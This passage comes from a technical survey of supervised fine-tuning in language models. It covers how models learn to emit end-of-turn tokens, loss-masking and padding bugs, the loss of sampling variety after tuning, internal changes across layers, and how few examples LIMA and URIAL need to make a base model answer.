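and the update makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable. Suppose the answer is finished and the student gives 0.8 to endoftext. Suppose also, with invented numbers for the teacher, that the teacher gives 0.95 to im_end and 0.01 to endoftext. Both models are very likely to stop. But if the student picks endoftext, its score is ln(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4, so the update makes the student less likely to stop in the only way it knows. In the Qwen3 run, the student's probability for endoftext fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

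They first tried adding im_end to the student's stop set, but response lengths followed almost the same path as before. The run produced 12,800 responses, which would total about 92 million tokens even if all of them had reached the length limit. At a probability of $10^{-11}$ per token, the expected number of im_end tokens among them is about 0.001. The software could now recognise im_end, but the student never produced it, and endoftext continued to receive negative scores.

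Pooling the ending tokens did work. Yang and colleagues added up each model's probabilities for all its ending tokens and treated the total as the probability of stopping. In the example above, the teacher's total is 0.96 and the student's is 0.8, so the score becomes ln(0.96/0.8), or about +0.18. The update now makes stopping more likely, whichever ending token the student uses.

Two other remedies did about as well on Qwen3. One moved all the teacher's ending probability onto endoftext before scoring. The second did the same and also removed the remaining ending tokens from the student's choices. Like pooling, and unlike the larger stop set, both changed the scores the student learned from.

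Pooling brought response lengths fairly close to the teacher's in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and less close in Llama 3.2. Lengths still rose at first in all three, so the mismatch between tokens is not the only cause of long answers. The experiments used single mathematics questions, where every ending token ends the response. In a conversation with tools, one token may hand control to a program and another may end the assistant's turn, so pooling could confuse the two.

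SFT avoids this problem because the written answer contains im_end, and the loss pushes that token up at nearly full strength however improbable it is. SFT can therefore teach an ending that the model would practically never produce by itself. Yang and colleagues argue that distillation would have trouble even if the teacher scored the whole vocabulary at every position, because the gradient of their objective weights each token by the student's own probability. They did not run that version, which takes much more computation, but the argument follows directly from the formula.

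### An accidental test of the ending token's loss

A fault in another training run shows what happens when the loss leaves out the ending token. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued pretraining a model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Scores improved on fifteen of sixteen benchmarks, but the score on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

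The token in this case separated documents rather than turns, and the training was not SFT. The token made up 0.1% of the corpus and appeared in the right places. But the training code masked it in the loss, so the model received it as context and never learned to predict it.

For 5,545 BBH problems with a fixed set of possible answers, Li and colleagues checked whether the text that the evaluation software had extracted from the response as its answer began with the correct option. They then repeated the continued pretraining with the same data and settings, but counted the ending token in the loss.

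| | Before continued pretraining | Ending token masked | Ending token counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the correct answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Of these, accepted as correct | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
| Of these, followed by extra text | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |
| Mean length of the extra text, in characters | 0.01 | 394.18 | 0.02 |
| BBH score, all problems | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |

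The model with the masked token reached the correct answer more often than its predecessor, but then kept writing. Among the responses that began correctly, the extra text averaged 394 characters, with a wide spread. About 60% of these additions began with a marker that introduces a new web page in the pretraining data. BBH scores most answers by exact match, so a correct option followed by part of a web page counts as wrong.

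Restoring the one loss term hardly changed how often the model reached the correct answer (69.25% against 69.31%). Almost the whole difference in score on these problems comes from a change in how often the model stopped once it had reached that answer. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives the accuracies Li and colleagues report for this group, 25.9% with the token masked and 69.1% with it counted.

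The earlier model could already stop, so it lost that ability during the masked run, probably because of how masking changes the gradient. Masking removes the one update in a thousand that raises the ending token's logit, but the token is still in the vocabulary at every other position, where each update lowers its logit a little. Training with a token left out of the loss as a target therefore slowly lowers that token's probability.

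Whether a failure to stop lowers a model's score depends on how the benchmark grades responses. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could keep improving while responses ran to the length limit, especially when the scoring program extracted the last boxed answer. An exact-match test would have marked many of the same responses wrong. A low score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it doesn't stop, and the quickest way to tell is to read a few complete outputs.

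### When the model writes the user's next message

Developers who fine-tune a base model often find that it answers the question, then writes the user's next message, answers that, and continues the conversation by itself. This failure usually has one of two causes.

On the first route, the model produces its end-of-turn token, but the software doesn't stop generating. The assistant's turn is now finished, so the template continues with a newline, the marker that opens a turn, and the word "user". A model trained with the loss on the whole dialogue was trained to predict all of this, including users' questions. Masking the user's messages removes that training, but the pattern is still in the context, and language models are good at continuing patterns.

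The remedy is to make the stop set match the template. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a guide to its fine-tuning software, gives the example of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a base model whose tokenizer comes with a chat template. The developer has to set the model's ending token to im_end, or its responses may not end correctly.

In the second case, the model never learned to produce the end-of-turn token, so the software doesn't receive the token that would make it stop. The text after the answer then looks more like the base model's usual continuations, such as another question. A developer can tell the two cases apart by printing the output with special tokens visible. If the end-of-turn token appears mid-text, the stop set is wrong. If it never appears, the problem is in the training.

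*How to convert from base to instruct*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes the second case with Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model gave proper answers but did not end them with eot_id, even after the user edited the configuration files by hand. Another forum member replied that every training example should end with eot_id and that the loss should include that token. In *Conversion from base to Instruct*, a similar thread about the same base model, the tuned model sometimes stopped correctly and sometimes ran on. These reports are brief and include no data, but they fit the measurements above. A model can learn to give proper answers before it learns to end them reliably, and editing the stop set doesn't make it more likely to produce eot_id.

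#### The padding token

A mask can accidentally exclude the ending token from the loss, usually because of padding. The network processes training sequences in batches, and the sequences in a batch normally have to be the same length, so the software extends shorter ones with a padding token. Padding has no content, so the software excludes it from the loss. According to Hugging Face's documentation for a common batching tool, the targets are a copy of the input, except that padding tokens get the label −100, as masked prompt tokens do.

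Some tokenizers have no padding token, and the SFT Trainer guide states that the software then uses the ending token by default. Suppose "Paris." and its ending token share a batch with a longer answer, and the software adds ten more ending tokens as padding. If it finds padding by looking for that token, it masks all eleven, including the real one after "Paris." The same happens to every other answer in the dataset, so the model gets no direct training to stop.

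An older version of Hugging Face's guide, *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, warned developers to use different tokens for padding and ending, because otherwise the model might not learn to predict the ending properly. The newer version doesn't repeat the warning. Software can avoid the problem by recording which positions it padded instead of looking for the padding token. A developer can check this by printing the targets for one batch. The ending token after each answer should have its own token number as its label, not −100.

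The training loss won't show that the ending token has been left out of it. In a forum thread called *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on texts with ending tokens. The loss fell steadily, yet every output ran to the maximum length. The user eventually traced the fault to the batching tool, whose treatment of the padding token had excluded the ending token from the loss.

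#### Cut-off answers and rare endings

Truncation can also remove the end-of-turn token from long answers. The SFT Trainer's default limit is 1,024 tokens per sequence, and the software keeps the start of a longer sequence and drops the rest. A developer who trains on long worked solutions without raising the limit would give the model many examples of answers with no end-of-turn token.

Even when every training answer includes its ending token, each answer has only one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* that this gives too little training signal for long texts. They trained small add-on networks for models that write reports on chest X-rays, where stock phrases such as "the lungs are clear" make up much of the text. Their loss gives extra weight to the ending token and to words for diseases. If the model ends a report too late, it may go on to describe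 findings that are not in the image.

The gradient on a very improbable ending token is already strong, so extra weight should matter less for raising the token's probability from near zero than for teaching the model when to stop. A model that gives the ending token a probability of 0.5 after a complete report stops there only half the time when sampling, and one example per report may be too few to correct this.

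### Complete answers and answers of the usual length

A model that stops at the right place may have learned to recognise a complete answer, or it may have learned how long answers usually are. Next-token loss rewards both. If every answer in a dataset had exactly five sentences, the model could predict the ending perfectly by counting sentences, without learning what a complete answer looks like. Counting alone would predict the ending badly if answers ranged from one word to fifty sentences, depending on the question.

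*The Devil is in the EOS* (Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva, 2025) describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues (2020) trained some models with an ending token and others without one. The training strings contained several kinds of brackets, nested up to a fixed depth, with every opening bracket later closed. The models trained without the token could handle strings up to ten times longer than those in training. Newman and colleagues concluded that predicting the token had led the other models to keep an implicit count of length, which tied them to the lengths they had seen.

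A string of brackets can end only when every bracket is matched, so the data contained a clear sign of completeness. But a string whose brackets are all matched can also continue with a new pair, so completeness alone doesn't determine where it ends. Length then provides extra information for predicting the end, and the loss rewards the model for using it. Many chat answers are similar, because a good explanation could usually stop a paragraph earlier or continue for another.

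Models stop both too early and too late, which also suggests that they learn typical lengths. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva cite examples of both errors. Kulikov and colleagues (2021) found that machine translation models give too much probability to short outputs and end too soon. A translation has a fairly clear end point, the end of the source text, so these models were not detecting well when a translation was complete. Yue and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on long image descriptions kept generating text after covering everything relevant in the image.

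Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva then tested what a model could write past the point where it usually stops. They took three models trained to caption photographs in about ten words and gave them further training that only lowered the probability of the ending token after each caption the model wrote. This training included no examples of longer captions.

On one set of detailed photographs, captions from the model BLIP-2 T5 grew from about 10 words to about 37. Their score for matching the objects, attributes and relations in detailed human descriptions rose from 30.9 to 47.1 out of 100. The model had been stopping at about ten words when it could have added a good deal of correct detail. The longer captions also contained more invented objects, so stopping early had also prevented some errors.

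Forbidding the ending token during generation, without further training, gave captions of about 32 words. GPT-4 rated their coherence at 1.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.91 for the original short captions and 3.45 for those of the retrained model. The ending token's probability is evidently connected to how the model plans the rest of its text, so a model that has finished its sentence has no good way to continue when the token is forbidden.

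The captioning models may have learned more than a word count, because the people who wrote their training data considered a ten-word caption complete. SFT can teach a model when the writers of its training data considered an answer finished, and their judgement reflects both content and habits of length.

A tendency to write shorter or longer answers can also carry over from one prompt format to another. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3 students trained with a particular prompt wording wrote shorter solutions than other students, even when the test used a different wording. Under one of the two test formats, their accuracy was about the same as the other students'. These students were trained by distillation on mathematics problems, so the size of the effect may differ for SFT on dialogues.

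None of these experiments shows whether an ordinary chat model stops because its answer is complete or because it has reached a usual length. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a model on data that includes many lists, none longer than ten items, and then asking it to name all 50 US states. A model that has learned to recognise a complete answer should continue to the fiftieth state, while one that relies on the usual length should be likely to stop soon after the tenth.

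## Which other tokens change, and what changes inside the network

Besides making the end-of-turn token more probable, SFT changes the probabilities of the tokens before it. Lin and colleagues measured how much by having a base model score answers that its tuned counterpart had written. They worked in three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always taking its most probable token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and the part of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
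3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's token stands in the base model's ranking.

Averaged over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Lin and colleagues called tokens outside the top three "shifted". They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, slightly below the 7.8% that the average implies. Of the tuned models, Llama 2 Chat had gone through RLHF after SFT, while Vicuna 7B v1.5 and Mistral 7B Instruct had gone through SFT only. All three had similarly low shifted shares, so the pattern does not depend on RLHF.

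Most shifted tokens were words of style or caution. They included polite openings ("Thank", "Hello"), words that start a list ("Here", "1"), words that begin a refusal or correction ("sorry", "cannot", "However"), and "Rem", the first token of a closing "Remember". Words that stated facts mostly kept their rank. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, along with most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

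The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's token had an average rank better than fifth in the base model's predictions, and near the end of an answer the base model's probability for that token could approach 1.

Lin and colleagues see these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's knowledge and capability come from pretraining and that later tuning mainly selects a format and style.

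### What the ranking leaves out

As in teacher forcing, the base model in this test receives text at every position that already looks like an assistant's answer, and it never continues from its own output.

A difference in one token can change the whole response, even if that token doesn't count as "shifted". In the earlier example about the capital of France, the base model's most probable first token was "What", so on its own it would have asked another question. "The" came second. Suppose the tuned model writes "The capital of France is Paris." and the base model, given each prefix, ranks every later token first. The two models then agree on six of the seven tokens, and "The" isn't "shifted" because it is in the base model's top three.

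High agreement per token also says little about whether two models would write the same text. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing, the chance of 100 tokens without a departure would be

$$0.777^{100} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-11},$$

and the first departure would come, on average, at the fourth or fifth token. Real departures are not independent. They cluster near the start, so later stretches agree for longer than this calculation suggests. Many are also harmless, such as "large" in place of "big". But an early departure changes the context for everything after it.

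Hewitt, Liu and colleagues make two further objections in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). The first is that the base model would have picked a different token 22.3% of the time, which they do not consider negligible. The second is that even if the share were tiny, finding the right tokens to change could be hard. A weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated. The second objection identifies a gap in the argument, but it isn't evidence that SFT makes complicated changes. Other experiments by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that fairly simple changes can do much to make a base model follow instructions.

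One changed word can also reverse an answer, though a count of changed tokens gives it the same weight as an extra "Hello". When Lin and colleagues asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, the base model Mistral 7B, prompted with example answers, correctly gave the new name, Meta. Mistral 7B Instruct replied, "No, Facebook did not change its name."

The ranking is better evidence about where knowledge comes from than the dog example is. Lin and colleagues report that the base model could write the dog answer fluently once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", so it already had the facts. But most of the difficulty for a base model is in starting an answer, and this test gives it the opening words.

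The log-probabilities that Chatterjee and colleagues measured support this too. The base models already gave responses a higher average log-probability than prompts, which is reasonable, since a question narrows down what comes next. SFT barely changed the average for responses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, even though these responses came from the training data. It changed the average more in Mistral 7B.

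However, an average over a whole response can hide a large change in one token. In a 300-token answer, raising an end-of-turn token's probability from $10^{-11}$ to almost 1 would add only about 0.08 to the average, but it would completely change when the model stops.

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the accompanying fall in the probability of prompts could hurt a model's understanding of instructions. But a model can use a question well without being able to predict it. Their results for Mistral also fit the suggestion poorly. Mistral scored best on benchmarks with loss weights that were zero for prompt tokens, and these left prompts about as probable as ordinary SFT did.

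### Less variety in repeated answers

A token can keep its rank while its probability changes a lot. Suppose a user asks a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A base model might give the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a tuned model 0.999 and 0.001. Both rank A first, so Lin and colleagues' method would count the position as unshifted, even though only the base model would answer in the proportions the user asked for.

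Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested requests like this one. They used five target distributions, including a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and a uniform choice among the numbers 1 to 5, and ran each request 200 times. They then computed the total variation distance between the target probabilities $p_k$ and the observed shares $q_k$:

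$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|.$$

A perfect match scores 0. A model that always gives the same answer $k$ scores $1 - p_k$, so a model that always answers "heads" scores 0.5 on the fair coin.

The tuned model had a larger average distance over the five targets in all three families. The gaps in this table were calculated from unrounded averages.

| Family | Tuning | Base model | Tuned model | Gap |
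|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | includes RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | SFT without RLHF, according to public descriptions | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The tuned Qwen model's distances on the five targets were 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.50. A model that gives one of the most probable answers every time would have exactly these distances, so the tuned model seems to have hardly varied its answers.

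Even before tuning, all three models did badly on the two targets that spread unequal probabilities over five options. Tuning also improved Llama's result on the 70/30 choice, where its distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

The Mistral result suggests that SFT can reduce variety without RLHF. OLMo 2's developers released a model from each training stage, so the stages can be compared. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL with verifiable rewards. SFT therefore accounts for about 40% of the total increase. The stages build on one another, though, so the later increases might have been different without SFT.

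Jang and colleagues also varied the size of the SFT update by subtracting the base model's weights from the SFT model's and adding a multiple of the difference back to the base model. In OLMo 2, the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.317 with the full update and 0.410 with 1.25 times the update. Further training on text without instructions did not raise the distance. Qwen2.5 Coder, which continued pretraining from the Qwen base model on trillions of tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

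The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears in the data, so it doesn't require the model to lose variety. But SFT data usually has one answer per prompt, and most prompts ask for a good answer rather than a random one. Putting nearly all the probability on one option lowers the loss on such data, and the model may do the same when asked for a random choice.

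Raising the temperature is not enough to restore the variety. A 70/30 split between two answers requires their logits to differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues found gaps between the top two logits of 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 makes the first answer about 1.2 million times as probable as the second. Temperature divides the logits, so reducing that gap to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

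GPT-4o could still describe the distributions. Over five targets, its average distance from the target was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it listed the probabilities or a set of examples in a single call. This is a fairly easy test of knowledge because the request already states the distribution, so the survey results are more informative. On 100 opinion questions from surveys of Americans, GPT-4o's direct estimates of how people had answered were off by 0.22 on average. When it answered as one simulated respondent at a time, the combined answers were off by 0.46. GPT-4o has no public base version, so these results don't show how much of the problem came from tuning.

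### Concepts specific to a chat model

These measurements compare only outputs, so they can't show whether tuning adds new processing to the network or makes different use of what the base model already had.

At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) looked for such patterns in the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version at layer 13, in the middle of the network.

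Their tool was a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one dictionary of patterns for both models. Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. For a given piece of text $x$, the crosscoder computes how active each latent is, $f_j(x)$, and keeps only about a hundred active. It then rebuilds the activations of both models:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

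Both sums use the same $f_j(x)$, but each model has its own vector $d_j$ for the latent and its own constant $b$. If a concept matters only in the chat model, its base vector should shrink to zero. The researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

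The value is 0.5 when the vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9.

An earlier way of training crosscoders exaggerates the number of chat-only latents. It penalises long vectors, so it can shrink a base vector to zero even though the base model uses the concept a little. It can also rebuild the same information in the base model from other latents. Minder and colleagues found 3,176 chat-only latents with this method, but a check showed that most of them also described something in the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder that instead kept only the most active latents in each batch, with no length penalty. It found fewer chat-only latents, and most of those passed the same check.

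The remaining latents were fairly easy to interpret. Several were active before refusals and responded to different reasons for refusing. One had an activation of 47.9 for a message expressing dislike of French people and zero for a question about building a bomb. Another responded to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user, missing information, requests to rewrite a text, and the length of answer the user wanted.

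About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, such as the markers around the user's message. In the dialogue about France, the template tokens include the five between the question mark and "Paris". At those five tokens, the network has processed the whole question but not yet produced any of the answer, so they are a convenient place to collect information about what kind of answer to give. The markers also appear in every SFT example but rarely in ordinary text, so training could attach new behaviour to them with little effect on how the model processes other text.

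To test whether these positions affect the output, Minder and colleagues ran the later layers of the chat model on the base model's layer-13 activations, except at template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Keeping the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents they had selected for comparison. Adding those latents had reduced the divergence by about half over the second to tenth tokens of the answer. A good deal of the chat model's behaviour therefore depends on what it computes at the template tokens, though far from all of it.

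The gap was more than three times as large over those early tokens as over the whole response. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that the base and tuned models differ most at the start of an answer.

However, a chat-only latent isn't necessarily a new concept, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that has become active in different places. The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations it failed to rebuild carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it rebuilt. Gemma 2's chat model also had RLHF after SFT, so some of the latents, perhaps especially those for refusals, may come from RLHF.

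### Where in the network the changes are

Minder and colleagues studied a single layer, so their results can't show whether tuning changes some parts of the network more than others. Two other studies compared all the layers, and both found the largest changes near the output.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with versions that had gone through SFT but no preference tuning. They used Mistral 7B and four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest OLMo 2 model, one measure, which equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. When they did their own fine-tuning, the weights also changed most in the last layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights changed about twice as much there as in the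 early layers.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models and ten datasets. The weight changes were again larger in layers closer to the output, but the changes that best predicted improvement on benchmarks were about 60% of the way through the network. This is only a correlation, since a good dataset might change the middle layers more and raise scores for some other reason.

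Zhao and colleagues tested the importance of the middle layers more directly by training only some parts of the network at a time. They divided each network into five equal segments and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, in selected segments. With OLMo 2 7B, training adapters in only the second segment from the input gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. Training only the first or last segment generally gave worse results than training all five.

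The studies found that middle layers matter most for these scores, but they differ on which ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues' best segment runs from 20% to 40% of the way through the network, while Harada and colleagues found their peak at about 60%. The difference may come from the models or the tasks, since the best segment also varied with the size of the OLMo 2 model.

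A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues is much weaker evidence. They replaced blocks of layers in a base model with the same layers from its SFT version. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to support a conclusion about which layers matter. A multiple-choice score is also a poor measure of whether the model would answer an ordinary question and stop.

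Fine-tuning can make large changes near the output and important changes in the middle because the layers do different work. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's output. In the largest OLMo 2 model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose above 60% on MMLU text within the last 14. The late layers apparently turn the network's internal state into a choice of token, so making "Here" or an end-of-turn token more probable may require large changes there. But the information that guides the choice can be present much earlier. In Gemma 2's chat model, latents for refusals and for the requested length of the answer were already active halfway through the network.

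## How little training makes a base model answer

Fine-tuning can change a network with surprisingly little data. OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations for the SFT stage of InstructGPT. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000, and other researchers have since made base models answer with far less.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the ordinary SFT loss and no preference tuning or RL. They took 400 questions with highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 examples from an academic collection of tasks, and wrote the remaining 200 examples themselves. They varied the prompts but kept the answers close to one style, that of a helpful assistant. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, and changed "This article"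 at the start of wikiHow articles to "The following answer".

They also ended every message with a new end-of-turn token instead of the base model's existing ending token. Each update used 32 examples, so one pass through the data took about 31 updates. They chose a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass, so it learned to answer and stop in roughly 160 to 310 updates and was trained on each answer's ending at most ten times. Some of the longest answers probably had no ending, because the wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens and the software cut everything off at 2,048.

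The team picked the version of the model by hand, using 50 spare prompts, because the loss was a poor guide to response quality. As training went on, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose while the model's own responses improved.

The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced it, propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". In their view, alignment (turning a base model into an assistant) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to select one format from the many in pretraining text.

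Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned with SFT on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's responses closely, judged half of them excellent and found that six did not do what the prompt asked.

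Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples left ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness about the same, while removing the quality filters lowered them by half a point on a six-point scale. The test used only one kind of data and one judge of helpfulness, so more examples might still improve other abilities.

The thousand examples each had one question and one answer, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example conversations and trained again from the base model, and the new version failed on 1 of 46 turns. They took the size of the improvement as further evidence that the base model already had the ability. The training data also had 13 examples of refusing all or part of a request, but LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

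### Three examples in the prompt

A base model can also learn the format from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL, that describes a helpful assistant and gives three questions with answers. The answers open in an engaging way, list their points where that suits the question, and close with a short summary. In one, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and suggests better ways to deal with the theft. The user's question follows in the same template, whose markers help the model begin and end its answer in the right places.

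GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 instructions on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety, using a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Base model | Question in a template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

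Much of the gain comes from style, since examples with plain answers raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed, though they thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need it.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the prompt on more models and found larger gaps between the base models and their tuned versions. They used MT-Bench, in which models answer questions and follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores each response from 1 to 10. Llama 2 70B and the first Mistral 7B came close to their tuned versions, but most of the others didn't. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with the prompt, compared with 8.74 for its tuned version.

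Most of the gap between the base and tuned models came from follow-up questions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. This may be because URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral 7B v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68.

Part of URIAL's success came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. With the same settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned model's scores hardly changed. SFT therefore seems to make good answers possible and also to keep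 them good when the software samples less probable tokens.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the questions and answers in the examples separately. On first questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 4.48 with the three questions alone, 6.83 with the three answers alone and 6.95 with both, so showing the model good answers was nearly as useful as showing it complete pairs. Answers taken from unrelated kinds of question lowered the score to 3.73.

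### Answers without their questions

Hewitt and colleagues found much the same in training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on the answers in the LIMA dataset (1,030 examples, counting conversations) and left the user's message empty. This changes the loss on each example from $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ to $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{empty message})$, so the training never connects an answer to its question. The fine-tuned model still receives questions as normal when it is used.

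A judge model compared each response with one from the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA, with a correction for length. Equal models would each win 50% of comparisons. The answers-only version of Llama 2 7B won 43.3%, and the untuned base model won 2.4%. The corresponding figures for OLMo 7B were 43.7% and 4.7%.

The words "user" and "assistant" in the template don't explain the result, since Llama 2 still had a 41.8% win rate with "A" and "B" in their place. Answers that reveal their questions by restating them don't explain it either. About a tenth of the LIMA answers begin this way, but OLMo had a 43.3% win rate after GPT-4 rewrote those openings.

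An, Kim and Kim independently ran similar experiments with four newer base models and three datasets in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). When trained only on answers, Gemma 2 9B gave acceptable responses 90% of the time, averaged over the datasets, and Gemma 2 2B did so 84% of the time. These models could also refuse unsafe requests if the training answers included refusals that explained the reason.

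Models trained only on answers still did worse than models trained on complete pairs. Answers-only versions of Gemma 2 9B won about 40% of comparisons with versions given ordinary SFT. Models trained on pairs formatted their answers better and met more of the separate requirements in a detailed request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pair-trained model met 77% of these requirements and the answers-only model met 69%. In one example, the user asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each one, and the answers-only model put the keywords first.

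A model can learn to answer well without seeing instruction-response pairs because base models already connect questions with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues drew random pairs of examples from the Alpaca dataset and checked how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other example's response. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after SFT on LIMA. OLMo's figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The models' true matching ability may be higher, because the test compares the probabilities of whole responses, so a short wrong response can beat a long right one.

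Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model can continue a question in three ways: with another question (probability 0.949), the right answer (0.05) or a wrong answer (0.001). Training on answers alone might make all answers 100 times as probable relative to other text. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the right answer has a probability of about 0.83, another question 0.16 and the wrong answer 0.02. Training raised both answers by the same factor, so the right one is more probable than the wrong one because the base model already ranked it higher.

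### Training on one narrow task

The answers in LIMA at least resemble what users want. Hewitt and colleagues next trained each model on a single task whose answers would be wrong for almost any other request, then tested it on general instructions. The win rates again compare these models with ordinary SFT on LIMA.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
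| Requests with Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school maths problems with solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
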